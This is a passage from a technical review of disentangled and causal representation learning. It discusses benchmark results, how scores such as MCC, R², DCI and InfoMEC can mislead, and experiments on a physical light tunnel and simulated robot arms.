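| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| BioAE | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Autoencoder + ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

(BioAE is an autoencoder with constraints inspired by biological neurons.)

ICA can only apply a linear transformation, so the rise in modularity from 0.39 to 0.65 suggests that the autoencoder had already captured much of the structure and mainly lacked the right rotation, as the theorem predicts. The combination also beats β-VAE on average, but most of its lead comes from Shapes3D. It ties with β-VAE on Falcor3D and is slightly ahead on Isaac3D. On the photographs of the robotic arm, it does no better than β-VAE and worse than β-TCVAE.

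It is also less compact than β-VAE, averaging 0.40 against 0.55, so it spreads single factors over more coordinates. Nelson and colleagues consider compactness the least important of the three scores. This is reasonable if the goal is to remove the lamp's influence from a representation, since several coordinates that encode only the lamp are as easy to delete as one. However, a less compact representation is less convenient for someone who wants to read the lamp's brightness from a single number.

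The comparison does not solve the selection problem from 2019. Nelson and colleagues followed an earlier protocol that uses the true factors to choose among trained models, so the scores show the best case for each method. They took the scores for the three specialised methods from the paper that introduced the protocol instead of retraining the models. Their recipe has only one setting to tune, which should make selection easier, but a user without labels would still have to choose a model.

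### Solving puzzles from separated factors

The 2019 test of faster learning used a very simple task, since the classifiers only had to read off one factor at a time. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) used a harder task modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. In every row, one to three factors stay the same. For example, the objects in a row may all have the same colour. The solver has to work out which factors stay the same and choose the missing picture from six candidates.

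van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 representations on Shapes3D and a modified dSprites, using most of the methods described above. They then trained ten puzzle-solving networks on each representation, or 3,600 in all. Early in training, representations with higher FactorVAE scores led to clearly better accuracy. After 100,000 training steps the advantage had largely gone, and the reconstruction error had become the better predictor. Given enough examples, a network can learn to undo the mixing by itself, but it can't restore information that the representation has lost.

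The early advantage lasted for about 20,000 steps of 32 new puzzles each, or 640,000 puzzles in total. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on Shapes3D with representations trained on pairs of related pictures. It again found a benefit only when the solver had seen relatively few puzzles.

These results are correlations, and disentangled representations may have other useful properties. In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) examined one they call informativeness, measured by how accurately a simple linear model can predict the factors. By this measure, the entangled list (*d* + *l*, *d* − *l*) is perfectly informative. They added 360 representations from BYOL to the 360 VAE-based ones. BYOL trains an encoder to give similar representations to altered versions of the same picture and does not try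 to separate factors.

BYOL did at least as well as the VAEs. On Shapes3D, the original type of puzzle solver reached 87.1% with BYOL's best representation and 84.8% with the best VAE's. On the modified dSprites, with a different type of solver, the figures were 78.1% and 66.4%. Yet BYOL's representations were much less disentangled, scoring 0.13 on Shapes3D against 0.60 for the VAE.

Among the VAEs on Shapes3D, informativeness had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.91 with puzzle accuracy from 2,000 steps onwards, while no disentanglement score correlated with accuracy above 0.65. When Nai and colleagues compared only representations that were about equally informative, the correlation with disentanglement shrank to at most 0.28 after 1,000 steps and at most 0.10 after 5,000. Much of the benefit that van Steenkiste and colleagues observed therefore seems to come from factors being easy to read,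 with separate coordinates adding a little at the start. This applies to solvers that can combine coordinates freely, and leaves open whether separate coordinates help a person inspect or change one factor.

### Combinations missing from training

Another argument for disentangling is that a system with separate coordinates for shape and position should cope with a familiar shape in an unfamiliar place. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this by removing pictures from dSprites and Shapes3D before training and then asking the models to reconstruct them. They made three kinds of gap:

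- a small block of combinations that specifies every factor, such as ellipses of a certain size and rotation in one corner;
- every combination of certain values of two factors, such as all squares in the right half of the picture, although the models saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right;
- a whole range of one factor, such as everything in the right half.

The models were ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs with a wide range of disentanglement scores. All of them could fill the first kind of gap, but none could fill the other two, and more disentangled models did no better. When shown a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while disentangled ones drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

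Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder directly on the true factor values, and it failed on the same combinations, so imperfect disentanglement cannot explain the failure. They then tried a task that rewards recombination, in which the model receives two pictures and has to change one factor of the first to match the second. The model learned a highly disentangled representation and solved the task on familiar combinations. But with the second kind of gap, its average error was 50 on the training pictures and 346 on the missing ones.

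A likely reason is that the decoder can learn one rule for drawing squares on the left and a different rule for drawing on the right. The training pictures include no squares on the right, so training does not correct the decoder's errors in drawing them. Separate coordinates put the factors in a convenient form but do not determine how the decoder combines them. Montero and colleagues suggest that a model may need a special mechanism for combining factors, or just more varied training data.

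Later tests point the same way, though results vary between data sets. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) reports that Schott and colleagues tested 17 learning approaches, which had moderate success on artificial images such as Shapes3D but much less on more realistic ones. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), classifiers had to recognise new pairings of shape and size from learned representations. Their accuracy was about chance on dSprites and MPI3D, but nearly 30% above chance for some models on Shapes3D. The same classifiers did well when the test images were a random sample, so the new combinations caused the difficulty. In August 2026, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* still described the relationship between disentanglement and this kind of generalisation as unclear, particularly when factors interact.

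### Factors that tend to occur together

In dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, every combination of factor values appears equally often, so the factors are independent. Factors in the real world are often correlated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of foot length and body height, which most people would regard as two factors even though tall people usually have longer feet.

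Training favors mixing correlated factors in a VAE with independent coordinates. If one coordinate held foot length and another held height, the model would generate tall people with tiny feet as often as tall people with large ones. It would assign too much probability to pictures that hardly ever occur, and so fit the data less well than a model whose coordinates stood for overall size and for the difference between feet and height. Träuble and colleagues proved that, when the true factors are dependent and the prior is independent, such a model can reach the best possible fit only if its representation is entangled. In the 2019 theorem, by contrast, the true factors fit exactly as well as the mixtures.

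To see whether training follows this incentive, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, mostly with the six methods from the 2019 study. They drew the training pictures so that two factors *c*₁ and *c*₂ tended to rise together, with probability proportional to

exp(−(*c*₁ − α*c*₂)²/2σ²),

where α matches the two scales and a smaller σ makes the link tighter. In one experiment, larger objects in Shapes3D usually appeared at larger viewing angles. The researchers examined the most disentangled of the 180 models that they had trained on the tightest version, as judged by a common score. One of its coordinates followed the line along which size and angle rose together, and another captured departures from that line. Even the best-scoring model had mixed the two factors.

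The models could still produce combinations of size and angle from outside the training distribution, so entanglement does not always prevent success on new combinations. When Montero and colleagues removed combinations altogether, their models could not produce them, which suggests that success depends heavily on which pictures are missing from the training data.

A small number of labelled pictures was enough to correct the mixed coordinates after training. Training instead on pairs of pictures that differed in only some factors, as neighbouring video frames do, also helped. This fits the earlier theorems about pairs of views.

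### More realistic scenes

The pictures discussed so far are simple, and few of them come with a causal model. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much larger set for testing causal representation learning. It contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 simulated scenes in four areas: people in rooms, physical processes, robots handling objects, and road traffic. Each scene has 3 to 129 causal variables. Because the simulator is available, researchers can change the causal rules or add environments.

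Chen and colleagues first compared four methods on pictures of a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light passing from one material into another. *Sufficient Change* looks for factors whose distributions differ between environments. *Mechanism Sparsity* assumes that few factors influence one another. *Multiview* and *Contrastive Learning* compare related pictures. They also trained a network on the true factor values to show what was achievable.

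The researchers used two measures. For the first, they paired each true factor with a different learned coordinate and averaged the strengths of the correlations. The second is the share of the variation in a whole block of factors that a regression can predict from the learned block, even if that block mixes the factors together. The table gives averages over the three scenes.

| Method | Individual factors | Factors as a block |
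|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true factors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the four methods recovered the factors well as a block, but none recovered them well individually. This is consistent with the theory for Multiview and Contrastive Learning, which guarantees only block recovery. The other two methods are designed to recover individual factors, but the scenes did not meet their assumptions. Sufficient Change requires at least 2*n* + 1 environments for *n* changing factors, and these data had only four. The causal graphs were also not especially sparse.

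Sufficient Change recovered individual factors clearly better when Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough environments. It did worse when they gave it wrong environment labels for the pictures of people in rooms, predicting the factors far less accurately than guessing the average every time. A theorem's conditions on environments can therefore matter in practice, even for a finite set of fairly complex pictures.

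Video was even harder. In one scene of falling objects and one of a robot in a study, five methods that use changes over time all scored about 0.25 or less on individual factors. One of them, the identifiable VAE, scored 0.19 in both scenes, compared with more than 0.95 in the simulation that followed its assumptions. The falling objects were also small, which made their movements hard to track.

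### What images made from listed factors can and cannot show

Known factors make failures easy to interpret. The network that learned from the true values in CausalVerse scored 0.99, so an encoder can extract the factors from the pictures. The low scores of the other methods must therefore come from their training or from assumptions that the scenes do not satisfy. The decoder that received perfect factors still could not draw a square on the right, so better disentanglement alone would not have been enough.

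A high score on these datasets does not readily carry over to other data. β-VAE and its relatives assume that factors are independent, which holds when a dataset contains every combination of factor values. Träuble and colleagues found that these methods separate factors less well when the factors are correlated. The photographs in MPI3D were taken with a real camera under real lighting, but they still cover every combination. CausalVerse has a richer causal structure, but that structure was designed by hand, and CausalVerse acknowledges that its images lack the sensor noise of real cameras.

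The list of factors is also a choice. dSprites describes a shape's position by its horizontal and vertical coordinates. A network that used distance and direction from the centre instead would get a lower score for encoding the same information. Nobody has a complete list of factors for cells under a microscope, so users can't compute these scores or use them to choose the best of 50 runs.

These images also test little of what "context" means in this subject. They have no application in which one factor matters more than another, and where there are several environments, the researchers supply the labels. The method in Sufficient Change could not detect that its labels were wrong. Even a perfect score would not show whether a system could detect, from the pictures alone, that it had moved from laboratory A to laboratory B.

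## How recovery of factors is measured and when the scores mislead

Many of the results so far were average correlations between learned coordinates and true factors, or shares of variation that a regression could explain. Both scores can be high for a representation that mixes its factors, and both can change when the data change, even if the encoder stays the same.

### Three scores for one encoder

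Suppose an encoder turns each cell picture into two numbers,

z₁ = 0.7*d* + 0.3*l* and z₂ = 0.3*d* + 0.7*l*,

where the drug's effect *d* and the lamp's brightness *l* each have a standard deviation of 1. The representation is entangled, because changing the lamp moves both numbers.

The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the most common score in research on identifiability. As with the scores for individual factors in CausalVerse, researchers pair each factor with a different coordinate and average the strengths of the correlations. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) specifies the pairing that maximizes this average. If *d* and *l* are uncorrelated, the correlation between *d* and z₁ is 0.7/√(0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.92. The correlation between *l* and z₂ is the same, so the MCC is 0.92.

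This score overstates how well the factors are separated, since the lamp still accounts for 16% of the variance of z₁. The 45-degree rotation (*a*, *b*), which mixes the two factors completely, has an MCC of 0.71. MCC can also be too low. A coordinate equal to *d*³ determines *d* exactly, but if *d* is Gaussian their correlation is only 0.77. Researchers can avoid this by correlating ranks instead of values.

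The *R² of a linear probe* is the share of a factor's variance explained by a linear regression on all the coordinates together. Here *d* equals 1.75z₁ − 0.75z₂ exactly, and a similar formula gives *l*, so R² is 1 for both. Mixing the factors does not lower this score, just as it does not lower the informativeness that Nai and colleagues measured.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores known together as DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They also start from a probe, but examine how much it relies on each coordinate. In the example, the weight on z₁ is 1.75 for predicting *d* and, ignoring the sign, 0.75 for predicting *l*, which makes shares of 70% and 30%. The disentanglement score of z₁ is 1 minus the entropy of these shares:

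1 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.12.

A coordinate that helps predict only one factor scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The overall score is an average over coordinates, weighted by how much each contributes to the probe's predictions. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor, to test whether a single coordinate captures it. Informativeness measures how accurately the probe predicts the factors.

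The choice of probe affects the disentanglement score. Eastwood and Williams tested one VAE on pictures of teapots, and it scored 0.67 with a linear probe and 0.86 with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

### When the factors are correlated

Now suppose that a laboratory usually pairs strong doses with bright lamps, so that *d* and *l* have a correlation of 0.95. The encoder is the same as before, but the correlation between *d* and z₁ is now

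(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.95)/√(0.58 + 0.42 × 0.95) = 0.996.

If the scientists brighten the lamp by one unit and leave the drug unchanged, z₁ rises by 0.3, so they would be wrong if they concluded that z₁ is the drug's effect.

| Encoder | MCC, uncorrelated factors | MCC, correlation 0.95 | R², either case | DCI disentanglement, either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*d*, *l*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7/0.3 mixture | 0.92 | 0.996 | 1 | 0.12 |
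| (*a*, *b*) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |

(The DCI column assumes a linear probe without a penalty on its weights.)

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this effect. For most linear mixtures, MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1 or −1. The pair (*a*, *b*) is an exception because *a* is the difference between two factors that now nearly always move together, so it correlates only weakly with either.

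R² stays at 1 for all three encoders, but it misleads when an encoder has lost a factor. If the encoder keeps only *d*, a probe can still predict the lamp's brightness with an R² of 0.95² = 0.90, because strong doses usually occur with bright lamps.

R² is also a poor test of whether a coordinate carries factors that it should leave out. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) describes a simulation with causally related factors in which one coordinate carried only the first factor but still predicted the second and third with R² values of 0.75 and 0.80. When the researchers deliberately mixed those two factors into the coordinate, its R² for the first factor was still 0.94, but the values for the other two fell to 0.54 and 0.66, so the coordinate looked less contaminated than before.

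The same paper proposes a score, T-MEX, which tests whether a coordinate still depends on a factor when the other factors are held fixed. It counts the test results that differ from the intended pattern, so lower is better. The clean coordinate averaged 0.12 and the contaminated one 2.00. In the cell example, z₁ would fail this test at any correlation below 1, given enough pictures, because it changes with the lamp even among cells with the same drug effect.

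### InfoMEC

An earlier paper, *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023), criticises DCI for depending heavily on the settings of its probe, such as the depth of the decision trees. It introduces InfoMEC, the set of modularity, explicitness and compactness scores that Nelson and colleagues used to compare autoencoders.

InfoMEC measures how much knowing a coordinate reduces the uncertainty about each factor. A coordinate's modularity is the largest of these reductions divided by their sum, rescaled so that an even spread gives 0. Stretching a coordinate does not change the information in it, so *d*³ gets the same modularity as *d*. Compactness is calculated the same way for each factor across the coordinates, and explicitness uses a linear probe.

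InfoMEC and DCI rank models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between InfoMEC modularity and DCI disentanglement, but their values are not interchangeable. Averaged over four image sets, a plain autoencoder scored 0.40 on modularity and 0.12 on DCI disentanglement. On Falcor3D, one of those sets, β-VAE tied with the paper's method on modularity (0.71 each) but scored much lower on DCI disentanglement (0.32 against 0.50).

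InfoMEC can still be too strict when factors are correlated. Suppose the drug is either present or absent, the lamp is either bright or dim, and the two match in 97.5% of pictures, again a correlation of 0.95. Even in the perfectly disentangled representation (*d*, *l*), the coordinate for the drug removes 83% of the uncertainty about the lamp, so modularity is only 1/(1 + 0.83) = 0.55 before rescaling and 0.09 afterwards.

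### Encoders with known faults

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on encoders that they had constructed by hand, so they knew what each score ought to be. They checked for four properties:

- The score of an encoder should not change with the correlation between the factors.
- It should be perfect if the encoder recovers everything that varies independently, and lower if anything is missing.
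- It should not change merely because the encoder uses more coordinates to represent the same factors equally well.
- It should be close to 0 for random numbers that carry no information about the factors.

None of the scores they assessed had all four.

MCC can be perfect even when an encoder loses most of the factors, because the score covers only factors that have a coordinate to pair with. When an encoder kept one of ten independent factors, its MCC was still 1.0, while R² averaged about 0.1. Joshi and colleagues also proved that DCI disentanglement and completeness remain perfect, since a lost factor has no importance for any coordinate and therefore no weight in the average.

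In their simulations, however, DCI disentanglement fell as the encoder lost factors. The scaling of the importances can explain the difference. With a linear probe, the weights for a lost factor are all zero, and the one remaining coordinate scores 1. With a random forest, the importances add up to 1 for each factor even if the predictions are useless, so the single coordinate appears equally important for all ten factors and scores 0. Eastwood and Williams used both kinds of probe, while Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, require importances that add up to 1 for each factor. The same encoder can therefore get a perfect DCI disentanglement score or the worst possible one, depending on the scaling. Informativeness is low either way, which is a good reason to report it too.

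Extra coordinates can make some scores too low and others too high. An encoder can represent an angle by its sine and cosine, which determine the angle together but not separately. For an encoder of this kind, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor to about 0.65 with ten, even though no information was missing. DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1. But for a linear mixture, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, although the factors remained just as mixed.

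Random numbers can also have a high MCC, because in a small sample some coordinates correlate with a factor by chance, and MCC uses the strongest correlations. With *m* coordinates and *n* samples, the chance score is at least roughly √(2 ln *m*/*n*) when there are many more coordinates than factors. Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise with half as many coordinates as samples. They advise distrusting MCC when *m*/*n* exceeds 0.1, but their formula suggests that this ratio is only a rough guide. For 4,096 coordinates, the formula gives a chance score of about 0.20 with 400 samples and 0.05 with 8,000, although *m*/*n* is above 0.1 in both cases. Scoring a random encoder on the same number of samples is a more direct way to check the chance score.

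These tests show which errors are possible, but not how often trained networks produce them. But the scores are widely used. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 conference papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025 and found that 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

### Choosing the list of factors

All these scores compare a representation with a list of true factors, which somebody has to choose. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of choosing with an electrical circuit with four quantities: temperature *T*, resistance *R*, current *I* and voltage *V*. Resistance depends on temperature through *R* = *R*₀(1 + α*T*), where *R*₀ and α are constants, and voltage is current times resistance, *V* = *IR*. Temperature and current therefore determine the other two quantities, so the circuit has only two degrees of freedom.

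A representation that contains only temperature (*T*) and current (*I*) has therefore lost nothing. If the researchers' list of factors is also *T* and *I*, the representation matches it perfectly. If they list all four quantities, two have no coordinate of their own, and a linear probe cannot predict the voltage exactly because it depends on the product of current and temperature. Joshi and colleagues found that none of the scores detected this kind of redundancy. If the researchers list resistance (*R*) and voltage (*V*) instead, the same representation is entangled, because changing the voltage at a fixed temperature moves one coordinate but changing the resistance at a fixed voltage moves both.

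The right list of factors depends on what someone wants to do. An engineer worried about overheating may want temperature and current, while one choosing a power supply may want voltage and resistance. The representation contains enough information to calculate either pair but gives no reason to prefer one.

Statistical independence does not settle the choice of factors either. Suppose the surrounding air sets a circuit's temperature *T*. If the power source sets the current *I* regardless of temperature, *T* and *I* vary independently, but if it sets the voltage *V*, *T* and *V* do. Which variables are independent then depends on how someone operated the circuit, which may have little to do with what the next user needs. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) likewise treats the choice of factors as specific to the application. In medicine, it calls for a clinician's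 judgement of what matters.

### Matching the score to the claim

| Claim | Suitable score | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor has its own coordinate, and the factors are independent | MCC | R² for every factor, and the MCC of a random encoder |
| Each factor has its own coordinate, and the factors are correlated | T-MEX, or MCC on test data in which the factors vary independently | The correlations between the factors |
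| The representation contains the factors, possibly mixed | R² on data not used to fit the probe | How well the factors predict one another |
| No coordinate carries more than one factor | DCI disentanglement or InfoMEC modularity, for independent factors | Informativeness for every factor, the type of probe and the number of coordinates |
| Repeated training runs agree | MCC between runs | The MCC between random encoders |

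Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors. R² is a sensible test of whether the factors are present, but it cannot show whether they are separate. It also suits theorems that guarantee recovery of the factors only up to a rotation. Eastwood and Williams note that disentanglement and completeness scores are not valid in that case, because they depend on which rotation training happened to reach.

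To assess separation, *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) trains on correlated data but measures disentanglement on test data without the correlation. Testing the 0.7/0.3 encoder this way would lower its MCC back to 0.92. Researchers with a simulator can easily produce such test data, but a hospital that never sees certain combinations of factors cannot.

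The last row of the table concerns statistical identifiability, which *ICE-BeeM* measures by the MCC between runs when the true factors are unknown.

Interpreting a published score therefore requires knowing whether the factors in the data were correlated. The 12,000-model study avoids this concern because its images cover every combination of factor values. Buchholz and colleagues, however, reported an average correlation of 0.98 on data whose factors influence one another, so their score cannot be fairly ranked against scores from data with independent factors. Their comparison with an ordinary VAE on the same data is still good evidence that the method helped. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) also compares methods only within the same correlation setting.

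Pooling environments can also create a correlation between factors. If laboratory B uses higher doses and dimmer lamps than laboratory A, dose and brightness are correlated in the combined data even if they are independent within each laboratory. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) reports an MCC averaged over separate environments alongside the overall one, which helps show whether pooling has affected the score.

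In CausalVerse, contrastive learning scored 0.97 for the factors as a block and 0.43 for individual factors. Part of the 0.97 could come from predicting missing factors from related ones, so it is weaker evidence of complete recovery than it appears. The 0.43 is more reliable evidence that the individual factors were poorly separated, because correlation between factors usually raises the score of a representation that mixes them.

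## Tests on laboratory equipment and cell images

Researchers wanted data with both a complete list of factors and the noise of real instruments, so they built a machine that photographs real light while a computer sets and records every input.

### The light tunnel

*The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) introduced two computer-controlled devices for testing methods of data analysis: a wind tunnel with fans and pressure sensors, and a light tunnel. Both run experiments without supervision. Randomised experiments, together with the physics of the devices, establish which settings affect which measurements.

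The light tunnel is a long box with a coloured lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Two polarisers sit between them on frames that motors can rotate. Each polariser is a filter that passes only light vibrating in one direction. The tests described here use five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarisers. Sensors also record the light intensity at three points, the current the lamp draws, and the polariser angles.

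The mixing function is fairly simple. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the lamp's settings until the camera overexposes, and the polarisers multiply the light by

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂).

When the two polarisers are at the same angle, all the light that passes the first also passes the second. Half of it passes when the angles differ by 45 degrees, and almost none when they differ by 90. The dimming depends only on this difference, so turning both polarisers by 10 degrees doesn't change it. A method needs subtler clues to recover each angle separately, perhaps reflections from the frames.

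The pictures contain enough information to predict the true inputs accurately. Gamella, Bing and Runge, who ran the 2025 test of causal representation learning on the tunnel, trained a small network on 5,000 pictures labelled with those inputs. On new pictures, its predictions explained 97.6% of the variation in the inputs in one data set and 91.4% in another.

They also built a simulated copy of the tunnel, which uses equations for the sensors and a small neural network for the pictures. The copy takes the same five inputs but has no noise. In the real tunnel, the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the sensors add their own errors. The polarisers change the relative strength of these two disturbances, so the noise is not a fixed amount added to a clean picture.

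The tunnel can test assumptions about the mixing function but not about causation in nature, because the computer draws the inputs from whatever causal model the researchers choose. Gamella and colleagues also warn that success in the tunnel doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, although a general-purpose method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on harder ones.

### How three methods performed

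Gamella and colleagues first tested the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, which trains a network to distinguish intervention data from normal data. To follow the method's assumptions closely, they drew the inputs from a linear causal model with Gaussian noise, then shifted the mean of one input at a time, which gave six environments of 10,000 pictures each. The MCC was 0.891 on simulated pictures but only 0.285 on real ones.

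The method also estimates the causal graph. It made 2 errors on the simulated pictures and an average of 7.6 on the real ones, counting a reversed arrow as two errors. Five training runs on the real pictures produced very different graphs. These counts somewhat understate the errors a user would see, because the researchers followed the original procedure of keeping as many arrows as the true graph has, a number that a user would not know.

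The second method, from a separate 2024 paper by Yao and others, looks for the factors shared by several views of the same event. One view was the picture, which depends on all five inputs. Another combined the current with readings from the light sensors in front of the second polariser, both of which depend only on the three colours. The last two views were the readings from the two angle sensors. Comparing the picture with the light readings should therefore recover the colours as a block, and comparing it with an angle sensor's readings should recover that angle.

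The method recovered the colours but not the angles, which is surprising because the angles looked easier. Each angle sensor's reading is almost exactly proportional to the angle, whereas different colour settings can produce similar light readings, which violates the theorem's requirement that each view be one-to-one. The encoders for the angle sensors worked well, and the failure was in the picture encoder. Gamella and colleagues suggest that colours are easier to find because a digital picture already stores red, green and blue separately, but they call this a guess made after seeing the results.

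CITRIS, which Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns from a sequence of pictures and a record of which factor someone changed at each step. For this test, the computer produced a sequence of 100,000 pictures. Green tended to follow red, blue tended to follow green, and the second polariser turned towards or away from the first depending on whether blue was brighter than red. At 70% of the steps, the computer also set one randomly chosen input to a random value.

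CITRIS assigns a group of coordinates to each factor. Ideally, a group predicts its own factor with an R² of 1 and the others with an R² of 0. On real pictures, the average R² for a group's own factor was 0.092, while the highest R² for a different factor was 0.620. Gamella and colleagues calculated these scores on pictures whose inputs varied independently, so correlation between the inputs cannot explain the 0.620, and CITRIS had put information about at least one factor in the wrong group.

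| Method | What the score measures | Real pictures | Simulated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | MCC (best is 1) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Multi-view | Recovery of the shared factors | Colours but not angles | Colours but not angles |
| CITRIS | Average R² for a group's own factor (best is 1) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS | Highest R² for another factor (best is 0) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

### Wrong assumptions or unsuccessful training

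A method can fail because the data violate its assumptions or because training does not reach the best solution. The simulated copy helps distinguish these two causes.

The contrastive method succeeded on the simulation but failed on the real pictures. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise, because the method's code assumes a noiseless mixing function. Noise may make it harder for the network to detect which factor an intervention has changed. But the simulated pictures may also lack other details of the real ones, so adding realistic noise to the simulation in small steps would test this explanation more directly.

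The other two methods did about as badly without noise, so noise cannot be the whole explanation for their poor results. When Gamella and colleagues trained the multi-view method's image encoder with labels instead, it recovered the angles with an R² of 0.993. The encoder could therefore represent the angles, which suggests that the multi-view training was at fault. For CITRIS, they could only speculate that one of its many components had failed and made the rest perform worse.

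To exclude simple mistakes, the researchers reproduced experiments from the original papers, searched over many training settings, and asked the methods' developers for help. They still could not rule out that a different network or more data would have worked, and concluded that the multi-view method and CITRIS probably failed because of both wrong assumptions and poor training. A practitioner would face the same uncertainty, and would also lack the true inputs needed to see that the method had failed.

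Gamella and colleagues did not use the true factors to help choose among trained CITRIS models, as the CITRIS paper had, because a user would not have those factors. This may look unfair to CITRIS, but they saw no sign in the scores they calculated during training that it had led them to pick a poor model.

A revised version with errata was published after discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues. The revision clarifies when different inputs to the tunnel give different observations, and corrects a statement about the R² score for the multi-view method. It explains that factors outside the shared block need not score near zero, because the inputs in that experiment were dependent. The errata mention no change to the results.

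Later studies have used the tunnel for other purposes. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses sensor data from the same benchmark to predict the reading of a light sensor behind the polarisers from the red setting, with both polariser angles hidden. The model receives 192 rows of measurements as context, half from normal operation and half from experiments on the green light. This tests whether a model can use measurements from other experiments, but not whether it can find the inputs, because the colour settings are already separate columns in the data.

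*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) uses tunnel pictures to study adaptation to new conditions. It keeps the representation from CLIP, an existing image network, and fits only linear rules on top of it. An experiment in *The Causal Chambers* illustrates why causes matter for this task. The researchers used linear rules to predict the first light sensor's reading. The rule that used only the reading's direct causes, the three colour settings, was the most stable across environments. Rules with more variables did better under the training conditions but worse after interventions that affected the extra variables. The variables were again known in advance, so the result supports using causal factors once they are known.

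### Recovering a group of factors from pictures of a robot

Interventions in practice often affect several factors at once. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, October 2026) therefore presents a method that separates the group of factors that the interventions change from the factors that they leave alone. This is a weaker goal than separating every factor, because the factors inside the group may stay mixed.

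Suppose a picture depends on the cell's age as well as the drug's effect *d* and the lamp's brightness *l*. The laboratory runs several batches in which it changes the doses, the technician's rule for the lamp, or both. If age influences neither *d* nor *l*, the difference between a picture's log-probability in one of these batches and in a normal batch depends only on *d* and *l*. If an encoder loses no information and confines all these differences to two of its coordinates, those two coordinates must contain *d* and *l*, possibly mixed together, but nothing about age.

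The theorem requires that every cause of a factor in the group also belong to the group. If the technician turned up the lamp for older cells, a change in the lamp rule would produce differences that depend on age, and the argument would fail. The interventions must also change the factors in enough different ways, which requires at least as many interventions as factors in the group. But the interventions can be soft, can have several targets, and need no labels identifying what they changed. Yao, Rancati and colleagues had proved a complementary result, which recovers the block of factors that stay the same.

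Acartürk and colleagues tested their approach on pictures of a simulated robot arm with six joints, seen from two cameras. They began with a favourable case, in which each joint had its own pair of interventions and an existing theorem guarantees recovery of every angle. Training used no labels, but they then used 1,000 labelled examples to convert the coordinates into angles. The typical error ranged from about 7 degrees for the best joint to 27 for the worst. RoboPEPP, a method that learns from labels, did slightly better on four of the six joints when it had about 6,500 labelled poses, or 5% of the data. With all the labels, its errors were 2 to 6 degrees.

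They then used videos in which the arm moved towards a goal. Each environment favoured movement of one joint, but the others moved too, and neighbouring frames were very similar, so the data violated the new theorem's assumptions as well. The representation had 32 coordinates, six of which the training objective reserved for the joints. Without that part of the objective, those six explained 23% of the variation in the joint angles, and the whole representation explained 77%. With it, the six explained 61% and the whole representation 67%, so concentrating the information in six coordinates lost some of it.

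This experiment tests less than the theorem guarantees. The interventions covered all six joints, and nothing else in the scene varied, so there was no second group of factors, like the cell's age, to keep out of the chosen coordinates. The result shows that the method can concentrate information in those coordinates, but it comes from a single training run on simulated data. Acartürk and colleagues found that they could not recover a joint well when it was hidden from the camera, so they needed two views. They describe the training objectives and settings in detail, but their reproducibility statement does not mention released code.

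### Choosing interventions from pictures

In all these tests the researchers fixed the interventions in advance. In *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (October 2026), Ding, Huang and colleagues let the system choose some of the interventions. One of their simulated scenes has a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a light, and the system must work out which of these seven variables influence which others.

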